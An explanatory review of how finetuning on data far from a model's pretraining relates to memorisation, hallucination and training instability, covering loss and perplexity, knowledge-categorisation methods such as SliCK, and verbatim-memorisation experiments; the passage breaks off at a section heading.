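# Finetuning language models on data far from their pretraining: memorisation, hallucination and unstable training

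## How language models are pretrained and finetuned

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous and varied body of text, then finetune it on a much smaller set of examples that show how to answer questions, carry out instructions or turn down harmful requests. People or other models write most of these examples, and some contain facts, wording or reasoning that the pretrained model would rarely produce itself. Engineers have long suspected that such examples do harm, though this suspicion covers several different claims that are easy to confuse.

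### Predicting the next token

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model (a model after pretraining and before any finetuning), questions such as "What is the capital of Toledo District?" The answer is Punta Gorda, a town in the south of Belize. The researchers varied the solved examples that came before the question in the prompt. The model's top answer was Punta Gorda with some prompts and Belmopan, the capital of Belize, with others.

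A language model answers a question in the same way as it continues any other text. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The model assigns "Charles" a high probability as the next token, and once "Charles" is added to the text, "Darwin" becomes the most probable continuation. For the question about Toledo District, the first token is the hard one to predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model assigns 0.50 to "Belmopan", 0.25 to "Punta", 0.25 to "Belize" (the start of Belize City) and almost nothing to the rest of its vocabulary. Once "Punta" is in the text, "Gorda" might have a probability of, say, 0.96.

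Training needs a number for how bad such a prediction is. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single token comes down to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

loss = −ln p(correct token)

The model gave "Punta" a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 1.39, and "Gorda" a probability of 0.96, for a loss of 0.04. The loss is zero at a probability of 1 and grows without limit as the probability nears zero. The training program computes the gradient, which is the set of slopes showing how a tiny change in each of the network's weights would change the loss. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next batch of text. Throughout training, the program uses teacher forcing, which means it gives the model the correct earlier tokens even where the model would have predicted different ones.

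Pretraining applies the same procedure to a very large corpus. Dolma, an open English corpus of web pages, papers, code and books that Jurafsky and Martin describe, holds three trillion tokens. The text needs no labels, because the next word is already the right answer. The model learns facts as a by-product. When it gets better at completing "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", for example, it has learned a fact about Virginia Woolf. The resulting base model is good at continuing text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. After the Toledo question, it might well produce another quiz question, because the web contains many lists of them.

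### Supervised finetuning

Supervised finetuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, but the data are pairs of a prompt and a target response. Training raises the probability of each token in the response. The loss normally excludes the prompt's tokens, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so in the Toledo example only "Punta" and "Gorda" count towards it. SFT can use far less data than pretraining. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which finetuning on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs was enough to make a model behave comparably to much larger ones.

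Jiang and colleagues describe SFT as imitation, which has a long-known weakness. Under teacher forcing, the model always continues from good text that someone else wrote, whereas in use it continues from its own output. One early mistake can therefore lead it into text unlike anything in its training examples, where further mistakes are more likely.

Because the dataset is small, the program usually goes through it several times, and each full pass is called an epoch. A model that has gone over the Toledo question fifty times will get it right even if it has learned little else, so researchers keep some questions out of training as a held-out test set. When accuracy keeps rising on the training questions but falls on the held-out ones, the model is overfitting, which means it is learning particulars of the training examples at the expense of accuracy on other questions. The standard remedy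 is early stopping, in which researchers measure accuracy on a separate portion of the data, the development set, after each epoch and end training when that accuracy peaks.

In experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, development accuracy peaked after five to ten epochs, and by fifty epochs the model answered every training question correctly. On a finetuning set with the natural mix of facts, test accuracy fell from 43.5% at the early stop to 41.8% after fifty epochs. The test questions do not overlap with the training questions, and the model has no documents to consult, so it must answer from what it learned in pretraining. Gekhman and colleagues therefore treat a fall in test accuracy as a proxy for a rise in false answers.

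### Entropy, perplexity and KL divergence

Research on finetuning often uses three quantities, all of which can be computed from the invented probabilities for the first token of the Toledo answer. The table compares the base model with a finetuned model that has learned the answer and another model that assigns high probability to the wrong one.

| Model | "Belmopan" | "Punta" | "Belize" | Entropy | Perplexity of "Punta" | KL divergence from base |
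|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.04 | 4 | 0 |
| Finetuned, correct | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.02 | 1.27 |
| Sure and wrong | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 100 | 0.60 |

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is, regardless of which token is correct. It is the average of −ln p over the possible tokens, weighted by each token's probability. For the base model, that is 0.50 × 0.69 + 0.25 × 1.39 + 0.25 × 1.39 = 1.04. The last two rows have the same low entropy, although one model is right and the other is wrong.

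Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it depends on the actual text and is high when the model gives that text a low probability. For "Punta" alone the base model's perplexity is 4, the same as if it had given four tokens equal probability. For the whole answer it is only about 2, because the near-certain "Gorda" lowers the average loss. A long response can therefore have a low perplexity even if the one token that carries the fact was very improbable. Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently.

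KL divergence (for Kullback–Leibler) is a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. For two distributions P and Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) × ln [P(token) / Q(token)]

It is zero when the two models agree everywhere. Its value depends on the order in which they are compared, and is 1.27 from the finetuned model to the base model but 2.42 from the base model to the finetuned model.

The average cross-entropy loss on a body of text equals the entropy of the text's source plus the KL divergence from that source to the model. If every writer answers "Punta Gorda" in exactly those words, the source has no entropy and the entire loss is KL divergence. If some write "It's Punta Gorda" instead, the source has some entropy, and training can't remove that part of the loss. In both cases, SFT reduces the KL divergence from the writers of the target responses to the model.

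### Learning from rewards and preferences

Developers rarely stop at SFT. *WildTrace* (2026) lists three usual components of current recipes: SFT, reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a scoring rule or a second model gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. The model therefore trains on its own text, which is the main contrast Jiang and colleagues draw with SFT. Developers often penalise KL divergence from the starting model to keep the trained model from drifting too far from it.

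Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, somebody asks how to embezzle money, and the preferred response declines while the rejected one starts explaining fake expense reports. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. It does this either through a separate reward model or, in direct preference optimisation (DPO), with a loss computed directly on the pairs (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*).

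### Where the target responses come from

In SFT, the responses usually come from a source other than the model being trained. Gekhman and colleagues name human annotators and other language models as the typical sources, and according to Lambert stronger models now generate most of the responses. A response may therefore contain a fact, such as the capital of Toledo District, that the model in training never learned in pretraining. The loss, −ln p, falls in the same way whether an update brings out a fact already stored in pretraining or adds a new one. Responses can also differ from the model's own in style and reasoning. For example, a stronger model's worked solution can use a method that a weaker model would hardly ever use. Researchers call responses sampled from the model in training on-policy, and responses from any other source off-policy.

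Developers also use finetuning to make a model behave the way they want. Xiao and colleagues attribute the need for this to pretraining, which teaches a model to predict text, not to follow instructions or to be honest and harmless. Developers often include an example only because the base model would have done something else, so leaving out everything the model would not have written is not much of an option.

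Finetuning examples that teach a model how to respond can also contain facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) finetuned a small base model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. The model's win rate rose from 38.8% to 50.5% on AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares answers. Developers finetune models to get this kind of improvement, but some of the examples also contained factual knowledge. These examples weren't labelled, and the researchers needed a second language model to find them.

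### Three claims about unfamiliar data

The suspicion about data far from pretraining breaks down into three claims:

1. Models memorise such data instead of generalising from it.
2. Such data makes models state falsehoods.
3. Such data makes training unstable.

Any of these could be true without the others. A model might memorise "Punta Gorda" exactly without losing anything else. Or the loss might fall smoothly throughout finetuning while the model's answers about the rest of Belize get worse.

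Memorising is not always a fault. No other quiz question implies that the capital of Toledo District is Punta Gorda, so a model that doesn't know this fact can learn it only by memorising it. Kaplan and colleagues make the same point about their data, which consist of isolated facts, so learning one helps little with another. The model can still generalise the task of giving a short answer and then stopping. Memorisation is a problem only when the model fails to learn a pattern that it could have generalised, or when it memorises text that it should not repeat. The second case concerns verbatim memorisation, in which a model given the beginning of a training text reproduces its exact continuation.

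The second claim requires distinguishing two ways a finetuned model can come to hallucinate, that is, to give a fluent but false answer such as "Belmopan" to the Toledo question. In the first, the base model never learned the fact in pretraining, so no prompt would have made it answer "Punta Gorda". Finetuning can then at most have affected whether the model guesses or says it does not know (a common conjecture is that SFT on unfamiliar facts teaches it to guess). In the second, the base model answered correctly, but finetuning on other material made it answer wrongly. Kaplan and colleagues call this factual forgetting. It is a case of catastrophic forgetting, which *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines as a loss of performance on earlier data or tasks through training on new data.

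The term "hallucination" can mislead in this literature. Kaplan and colleagues use it only for forgetting, and Gekhman and colleagues are also concerned with errors about things the model already knew. When either group reports that finetuning increases hallucinations, they mean on questions the model could once answer. Their results do not settle what happens on questions it could never answer.

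A fact like the Toledo one is hard to classify as known or unknown, because PaLM 2-S got it right with some prompts and wrong with others. If a base model answers correctly with four prompts out of ten, one wrong answer after finetuning may not be due to forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping only facts that the model gets right with every prompt they try and those it never gets right.

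The third claim is that finetuning on unfamiliar data makes training unstable, meaning that the loss jumps about or climbs instead of settling. Unfamiliar data might do this because the loss on a target token rises as the model gives that token a lower probability. A token with a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, while one with a probability of one in ten thousand has a loss of 9.2. Training on a response with many such unlikely tokens might change the weights enough to disturb whatever else they encode.

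## What makes a finetuning example far from pretraining

All three claims concern data far from pretraining, but research on finetuning measures that distance in five ways: how much an example's word sequences overlap with the pretraining text, its perplexity under the base model, whether the model knows the fact in it, the probability of each token together with the entropy of the prediction, and whether the response is on-policy. An example can be far by one measure and near by another, so a result about "unfamiliar" data may hold for only one measure.

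### Overlap with the pretraining text

The most direct method is to look the example up in the pretraining corpus. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, did this with short factual statements and Dolma, the open corpus behind the OLMo models. They split each statement into 6-grams (runs of six consecutive tokens), counted how often each one occurs in Dolma, and took the logarithm of the average count:

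overlap = ln [(count₁ + count₂ + … + countₘ) / m]

Because the averaging comes first, one stock phrase can make a mostly new statement look familiar. A statement with ten 6-grams, nine that never occur in the corpus and one that occurs 10,000 times, scores the same as a statement whose 6-grams each occur 1,000 times.

A cruder version uses single words. *TuneAhead* (2026) computes the KL divergence from the word frequencies of a finetuning dataset to those of a reference pretraining corpus. This ignores word order, so replacing "Paris is the capital of France" with "Paris the capital of France is" would not change the result, although the two sentences have no 6-gram in common. Both versions also ignore meaning, so a paraphrase of a well-covered fact can have no overlap with the corpus, and a new fact can consist almost entirely of common phrases.

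Most pretraining corpora are closed, so usually only the developer can do the look-up. Haller and colleagues could do it only for OLMo. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) uses Basque and web navigation as finetuning tasks, chosen as rare in Llama 3's pretraining based on standard practice and the developer's technical report. The researchers used an approximation of the earlier training data, and they acknowledge that the similarity of two data distributions is hard to quantify.

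Even when the pretraining corpus is available, similarity measures can give conflicting answers about how far a finetuning dataset is from it. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on Dolma and finetuned them on symbolic music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. They measured how much mixing some of the specialist text into pretraining improved the final test loss. The improvement should be larger for a field that Dolma covers poorly, and it was 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. The researchers compared this order with five measures of similarity to Dolma: divergences over single words, word pairs and word triples, a similarity score called MAUVE, and a classifier that distinguishes the two corpora. All five had tracked the improvement closely in a controlled translation experiment, where only the share of Japanese in pretraining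 varied. Across the three real fields, they differed on which was closest to Dolma.

Only an ordinary model's loss after finetuning ranked the three fields correctly. This is weak evidence for the measure, since a random ranking would be correct one time in six. The loss is also available only once finetuning is over.

### Perplexity under the base model

When researchers can't search the pretraining corpus, they can use the model's perplexity instead. A model should give higher probabilities to text that resembles its training data, so high perplexity suggests that the pretraining data contained little like the example. Haller and colleagues tested this assumption on a dozen versions of one set of statements, some with typos or stray punctuation, some with unusual word order and some in French or Spanish. Average perplexity and 6-gram overlap with the pretraining data had a correlation of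 −0.69. This supports using perplexity as a rough proxy when comparing whole datasets, but gives weaker support for using it on single examples. The perplexities also came from an instruction-tuned OLMo model, whose probabilities had already been changed by finetuning.

An answer can have a low perplexity even when the model gives a low probability to the token that carries the fact, as with "Punta Gorda". A 20-token answer in which every token has a probability of 0.71 has a perplexity of 1.41, and so does an answer with 19 certain tokens and one name token at a probability of one in a thousand. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith, 2026) therefore also computes the variance of the loss across tokens, which is 0 for the first answer and about 2.3 for the second.

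Perplexity also depends on how predictable a type of text is in general. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022), a model trained to summarise articles from XSum, a news dataset, gave lower perplexity to text from a different dataset, CNN/DailyMail, than to text from XSum. Measured by perplexity, unfamiliar but formulaic text can therefore appear closer to the training data than the text the model trained on.

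Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, object that perplexity counts only exact wording. They define the familiarity of a response as its average similarity to the responses that the model would write:

familiarity(response) = Σ P(own response) × similarity(own response, response)

If similarity is 1 for identical text and 0 for everything else, the sum reduces to the probability of the response, which is used to compute perplexity. The resemblance between a response and the model's usual answer then adds nothing to the sum, even if the response only rewords that answer.

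They also found errors in the other direction. Step-by-step answers often had low perplexity even on tasks where the model would hardly ever have started such an answer unprompted, because the rest is easy to predict once the first few tokens are in place. To correct for this, they put one of the model's own answers to a different question into the prompt, as a sample of its style, before computing perplexity. For Mistral-7B on school mathematics problems, this reversed the order of two sets of solutions. Ordinary perplexity was 1.96 for solutions that Claude wrote directly and 2.09 for step-by-step ones, whereas the adjusted figures were 2.45 and 2.26.

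### Whether the model knows the fact

Overlap and perplexity apply to text. To find out whether a base model knows a fact, researchers have to question it, and the answer can change with the prompt, as it did for the capital of Toledo District. Gekhman and colleagues made this variation the basis of their measure, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). For each question and its reference answer, the procedure is as follows:

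1. Write ten prompts. Each has four solved questions of the same kind, picked at random, followed by the question under test. If the question is about somebody's occupation, the solved ones are about other people's occupations.
2. For each prompt, record the greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at every step. This gives 10 answers.
3. For each prompt, draw 16 further answers at random, from the 40 most probable tokens at each step and at a temperature of 0.5 (a setting that favours the likelier tokens). This gives 160 answers.
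4. Count the answers that match the reference answer exactly.
5. Assign one of four categories from the two counts.

| Category | Correct greedy answers | Correct sampled answers | Example from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All 10 | Any number | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | 1 to 9 | Any number | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
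| WeaklyKnown | 0 | At least 1 | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

Consider an invented question, "Where was Marta Oddvik born?", with the reference answer Tromsø. Suppose the ten greedy answers are Bergen seven times and Oslo three times, and the 160 sampled answers are Bergen 96 times, Oslo 59 times and Tromsø 5 times. None of the greedy answers is correct, but 5 of the 160 sampled answers are (about 3%), so the fact is WeaklyKnown. It would have been MaybeKnown if one greedy answer had been Tromsø, and Unknown if no greedy or sampled answer had been.

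A correct answer may be only a lucky guess. A model that knows nothing about Oddvik, but recognises the surname as Norwegian and guesses among Norwegian cities, might give the correct answer, Tromsø, 2% of the time. Over 160 independent draws, it would have a 96% chance of being correct at least once. WeaklyKnown therefore mixes faint knowledge with good guessing. This matters because Gekhman and colleagues count it as Known when they divide their data in two. The risk of mistaking guesses for knowledge varies with the type of question. Of the 7,890 training questions that ask which country something is in, only 364 were Unknown, compared with 4,170 of the 7,921 that ask where a person was born.

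Exact matching also makes the opposite error, rejecting correct answers that are worded differently. Gekhman and colleagues inspected 100 answers that had failed to match and found that 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases and four were more or less specific than the reference. After finetuning on other questions, the model answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, so it could recall few of these facts. They also tried a simpler method, which presents the reference answer in a single prompt and measures the probability that the model gives to "True". When this method labelled the same share of questions as unknown, the finetuned model could answer more of them than of those labelled by exact matching.

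A model may nevertheless store a fact that it never produces. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models, and trained a simple classifier to score candidate answers using the models' internal activations. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. SliCK would class such a fact as Unknown. Finetuning on it might bring out stored knowledge, which could have different effects from adding new knowledge.

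Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, use a continuous measure, the unfamiliarity score. They too give the base model a few solved examples and a question, but they score the quality of its output in a way that depends on the task:

- For trivia questions, they draw 12 answers and count the wrong ones. An example is unfamiliar if more than six are wrong.
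- For multiple-choice questions, the score is −ln p for the correct letter, and an example is unfamiliar above 0.36. This corresponds to a probability below about 0.70.
- For biographies and plot summaries, they draw two responses and take the average number of false facts.

The scores suit tasks that SliCK can't handle, such as writing long biographies, which won't match a reference text exactly. But the scores are not comparable across tasks, and a wordy biography can score higher just because it contains more claims.

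"Unfamiliar" in this sense covers much more than "Unknown". With a 3% success rate, the Oddvik question would almost certainly produce 11 or 12 wrong answers out of 12, which makes it unfamiliar even though SliCK classes it as Known. A multiple-choice question is unfamiliar even if the model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.65 and would pick it every time under greedy decoding. The two groups therefore experimented on different sets of examples, so their results can disagree without contradicting each other.

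### Token probability and entropy

A model that gets the Oddvik question wrong may spread its probability over many answers or put most of it on one wrong answer. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases by the probability of each target token and the entropy of the model's whole prediction at that point.

In the earlier Toledo example, the model that was confident in the wrong answer gave "Punta" a probability of 0.01, and its entropy was only 0.11. A model that spread its prediction evenly over 100 place names would give "Punta" the same probability, but its entropy would be ln 100, or about 4.6. The loss and perplexity of "Punta" are the same in both cases, so we can't use either to tell whether a model is unsure or confident in another answer. Diao and colleagues call tokens with low probability and low entropy "confident conflicts". When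 they plotted tokens by probability and entropy, they found a prominent cluster of confident conflicts in ordinary SFT data. Responses that the model had written itself had no such cluster, because their tokens had either high probability or high entropy.

A confident conflict can be about wording rather than facts. In one of their illustrations, the model predicts "ball" and the target is "truncated icosahedron", though both may be true of the same object. The cut-off is relative to the dataset. In a first experiment, they selected tokens in the lowest 15% of the dataset for both probability and entropy, and every dataset has a lowest 15%, however well it suits the model.

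### On-policy and off-policy responses

The last measure is where a response came from. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) distinguishes on-policy from off-policy training by the source of the prefixes, where a prefix is the prompt plus the part of the response written so far. Prefixes come from a fixed dataset in SFT and from the model itself in reinforcement learning.

Nie separates the source of the prefixes from the source of the training signal because the two can differ. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes a prefix and a teacher model supplies the continuation to learn from. The prefix is on-policy, but the target may include tokens the student would rarely choose. A response can also stop being on-policy as the model changes, for example when a developer samples a thousand answers from the base model and then trains on the same answers for several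 epochs.

Off-policy responses vary in how far they are from the model's distribution. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) measured the perplexity of several sets of answers under Mistral-7B and Llama 2 13B. Answers by GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 had much lower perplexity than those by human annotators, though all were off-policy. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) reports a similar ordering for Llama 3 8B. The dataset's reference answers had the highest mean perplexity, at 4.83, the model's own answers had the lowest, and rephrased answers were slightly above the model's own.

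An on-policy response can still be false. If a base model wrongly writes that the capital of Toledo District is Belmopan, the sentence is on-policy and close to the model by every measure that uses its probabilities.

### Where the measures disagree

The table applies the measures to five awkward examples, taking each whole sentence as the target response. The entries follow from the definitions, and real models will differ in detail.

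| Finetuning example | Overlap with corpus | Perplexity | SliCK category | Probability and entropy at the key token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact, odd wording: "Paris the capital of France is" | Far | Far | HighlyKnown | Low, often low | Off-policy |
| Unknown fact, ordinary wording: "Benedict is located in Hubbard County" | Near, except around the names | Near in a long response | Unknown | Low, high | Off-policy |
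| Random identifier: "The locker code is fcfb42" | Far | Far | Unknown | Low, high | Off-policy |
| Correct solution by a stronger model | Depends on the wording | Often near | Does not apply | Mostly high probability | Off-policy |
| Contradiction: "Barack Obama was born in London" | Near | Near in a long response | Unknown | Low, low | Off-policy |

The sentence about Paris is HighlyKnown because SliCK tests the fact with an ordinary question, but odd wording may affect the knowledge as well. Haller and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell true statements from false ones. On plainly worded statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B scored a true statement above a false one at least 96% of the time. Their accuracy fell as typos, inverted word order and translation raised the perplexity without changing the content. The researchers trained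 new probes for each version, so the decline isn't simply a failure of old probes on new text. A fact may be known in one wording and much less securely in another, and SliCK tests only one wording.

The random identifier gives a response high perplexity, because the model can do little better than guess each character from 16 possibilities. It adds nothing to the loss when it appears in the question, since SFT normally excludes the prompt. Kaplan and colleagues taught models facts such as the country of "Loc_fcfb42", where the only target is the ordinary word "Greece", and similar facts about invented names that resemble real ones, such as "Bergadena". Both kinds of fact were new to the models, but the facts about realistic names caused forgetting, while those about identifiers caused almost none. None of the five measures directly captures how closely a new name resembles the names a model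 already stores.

SliCK is of little use for the stronger model's solution, which may use only facts that the weaker model knows but combine them in a way that the weaker model would not have found. The solution's perplexity can still be low, because most of its tokens are routine algebra or connecting phrases. Most of the distance from pretraining comes from the few tokens that determine the method, and these barely affect an average over several hundred tokens.

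Even the two tests of knowledge disagree about the false claim that Obama was born in London. With London as the reference answer, SliCK classes it as Unknown, because the model never outputs London. The unfamiliarity score, if it compares the model's answers with the truth, classes the question as familiar, because the model reliably answers Honolulu. Gekhman and colleagues decided against invented facts because a false birthplace for a famous person changes something the model has already learned, and they wanted to study additions. Using real facts does not remove the problem entirely, since a model can also be confidently wrong about a real fact, and SliCK puts that in the same category as having no idea of the answer. Of the five measures, only probability together with entropy distinguishes these two cases.

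## Verbatim memorisation of finetuning text

In tests of verbatim memorisation, models tend to memorise passages that were close to their pretraining data, although enough repetition can make them memorise surprising ones too. For whole passages, these results mostly go against the first of the three claims, that models memorise data far from pretraining instead of generalising from it.

### The extraction test

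Borkar and colleagues use a common version of the test:

1. Take a sequence from the finetuning data and give the finetuned model its first 50 tokens.
2. Let the model generate 50 more by greedy decoding.
3. Count the sequence as memorised if all 50 match the original.

This is a strict standard. If a model's top choice were right 95% of the time at each position, independently, it would get all 50 right only about 8% of the time. In *AI Safety*, a study of finetuning on medical case reports, Savine (2024) describes a model that wrote "maternal use of nimesulide" where the original text ended in "maternal nimesulide use". The model's version reveals the same information but would fail an exact test. In tests on code and chat logs, Borkar and colleagues counted about three times as many sequences as memorised when they also accepted close matches. The passage length is also a convention. In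 *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) give the model 32 tokens and require it to reproduce the next 32, and they question whether such a strict cut-off is a robust definition.

A model can also pass a memorisation test without having memorised anything. One sequence that counted as memorised in the experiments by Borkar and colleagues lists the whole numbers from the fifties into the eighties, which any competent model could continue. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, which compares the probability of a continuation after its own beginning with its probability regardless of the beginning. This excludes stock phrases that the model would write almost anywhere. The list of numbers would still count as memorised, because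 50 is likely after 49 and unlikely in most other places.

A model can learn a fact without memorising the text verbatim. If it has learned the capital of Toledo District, it can give the answer in any wording, yet it may be unable to reproduce a single sentence from its training data. Gekhman and colleagues found that models fit unknown facts slowly, but they measured answers to questions, so their result may not hold for memorising passages.

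Models can also memorise text before they overfit. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, finetuned models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 examples for up to eight epochs. They tested shorter passages, giving the model 12 to 20 tokens and checking whether it reproduced the next 20. Memorisation rose steeply in the first few epochs, often before perplexity on held-out text reached its minimum, so a developer who stops training at that minimum to avoid overfitting may already have a model that recites its training data. Partial overlap with the training text gave an earlier warning. In the epoch before a model reproduced a passage exactly, its output typically shared an unusually large number of four- to six-token runs with the original. Stopping once the average share of matching runs reached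 20% reduced memorisation with little loss of performance.

A finetuned model may also recite text that it memorised in pretraining. Borkar and colleagues therefore discarded every sequence that the base model could already reproduce. But a sequence on which the base model got 49 of the 50 tokens right would remain in the data.

### What models memorise in a single pass

Borkar and colleagues finetuned three base models on each of six datasets. Each run was one epoch over a million sequences of 128 tokens. The table gives the percentage of sequences that each model memorised. The last column, from a second sample of the same data, gives the share of Pythia's memorised sequences that were among the 1% with the lowest perplexity under the base model.

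| Dataset | Pythia 1.4B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Llama-3.2 1B | Found in the lowest-perplexity 1% (Pythia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (web pages) | 0.015% | 0.034% | 0.048% | 89% |
| PG-19 (books) | 0.053% | 0.061% | 0.16% | 96% |
| OpenWebMath (mathematics) | 0.31% | 0.82% | 0.69% | 39% |
| The Stack (code) | 2.56% | 3.97% | 3.23% | 28% |
| WildChat (chat logs) | 4.09% | 4.60% | 6.12% | 7% |
| Enron (email) | 4.59% | 2.94% | 4.11% | Not tested |

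A random 1% of the data would contain about 1% of the memorised sequences. Low perplexity predicts memorisation very well for web pages and books, but much less well for chat logs.

The researchers improved on this by combining six features computed before finetuning: the text's compressibility, its perplexity, the variance of its loss across tokens, the size of its gradient, and the absolute and relative drops in its loss after one gradient step on that sequence alone. They trained a classifier on the outcome of one finetuning run. For Pythia, it ranked a random memorised sequence above a random non-memorised one with a probability between 0.900 for chat logs and 0.999 for books, where guessing would give 0.5. Compressibility alone predicted memorisation poorly. A classifier trained on one model family also worked on the other two, with an average score of 0.924, compared with 0.964 within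 a family.

On average, the memorised sequences had a lower loss under the base model than the others, and their loss fell by a larger proportion after one step. This counts against the simple claim that models memorise text most when it is far from their pretraining data. The strictness of the test helps explain the pattern, since the correct token must be the model's top choice at all 50 positions. If the base model already gets 48 of them right, finetuning has to change only two predictions, whereas it may have to change 30 in a passage the base model predicts poorly.

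All six datasets that Borkar and colleagues used contain kinds of text that are common in pretraining, and PG-19 is part of the Pile, Pythia's pretraining corpus. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about memorisation of a language or notation that the base model has hardly seen. Borkar and colleagues also trained on plain text and did not study instruction tuning.

### Why models memorise some surprising passages

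Some memorised sequences started with a high perplexity. To find out why, Borkar and colleagues divided the data into four categories. The first contains sequences with an average starting loss below 0.1 per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability above 0.90. They sorted the remaining sequences by how much their loss dropped after one gradient step, compared with others of similar starting loss: faster (the top quarter), moderate (the middle half) or slower (the bottom quarter).

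The next table gives their results for Pythia on OpenWebMath. They measured overlap by counting how often the eight-token runs in a sequence's last 50 tokens occur in other text. The figures are medians.

| Category | Share of memorised sequences | Overlap with pretraining text, all sequences | Overlap with finetuning text, memorised | Overlap with finetuning text, comparable but not memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
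| Low starting loss | 20% | 1,800 | 199 | 148 |
| Faster drop | 61% | 19 | 4,700 | 35 |
| Moderate drop | 16% | 13 | 3,300 | 21 |
| Slower drop | 3% | 10 | 1,500 | 38 |

The base model tends to learn a sequence more easily when the sequence overlaps more with the pretraining text. Whether the model memorises it depends far more on repetition within the finetuning data. In the faster category, memorised sequences overlapped with the rest of the finetuning data over a hundred times as much as unmemorised sequences that were equally easy to learn.

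Several of the memorised passages contain the same notice from GMAT Club, a test-preparation forum, thanking users for trying its practice timer. One of these passages had a starting loss of 4.3 per token, or a perplexity of about 74, so the base model predicted it very poorly. A single gradient step lowered that loss by only 0.04, so training on the passage once would hardly have been enough to memorise it. But the notice recurs across the dataset in otherwise different sequences, so the model trained on it many times.

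Chat logs depart furthest from the general pattern. Only 28% of the chat-log sequences that Pythia memorised were in the faster category, barely more than the 25% expected by chance, and 21% were in the slower one. When the researchers kept duplicates in the data, the number of copies and compressibility together predicted memorisation in chat logs with a score of 0.96, against 0.79 for perplexity and loss variance. Pythia's memorised emails shared more 32-token runs with the rest of the data than comparable emails did, which fits the role of repetition, but they shared fewer eight-token runs. Borkar and colleagues suspect that headers and disclaimers inflate the eight-token count for all emails.

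These are correlations in existing text. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, varied repetition themselves by planting secrets. They finetuned models to rewrite emails and added a random four-digit code to some of the target responses. Afterwards they ranked the true code among all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave it, and converted the rank into a score called exposure:

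exposure = log₂(10,000) − log₂(rank)

The exposure score is 13.3 if the true code ranks first and 1 if it ranks 5,000th. In one experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, the planted emails appeared between 2 and 64 times each. Even codes that appeared twice had clearly raised exposure, and greedy decoding recovered many of those that appeared four times. But when every planted email appeared only twice, exposure was only at the baseline. The frequent codes had apparently made the rare ones easier to learn, perhaps by teaching the model that such emails end in a code. Codes seen very late in training could also be memorised more strongly than more frequent codes seen earlier.

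Whether the prompt showed the code had the largest effect on memorisation. The model barely memorised a code that was visible in the email to be rewritten, even after extensive repetition, but later recall could become reliable if the prompt hid the code. This is because a model that can copy the code from the prompt soon gives it a probability near 1, so the loss leaves almost no gradient to store it in the weights. When the code is hidden, the loss stays high until the model has stored it.

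Memorisation therefore requires some surprise, because a model can predict or copy unsurprising text without storing it. But a four-digit code contains only four surprising tokens, so a few repetitions can be enough to memorise it. A 50-token passage in which most tokens are surprising should need many more repetitions.

### Studies that found no link or the opposite one

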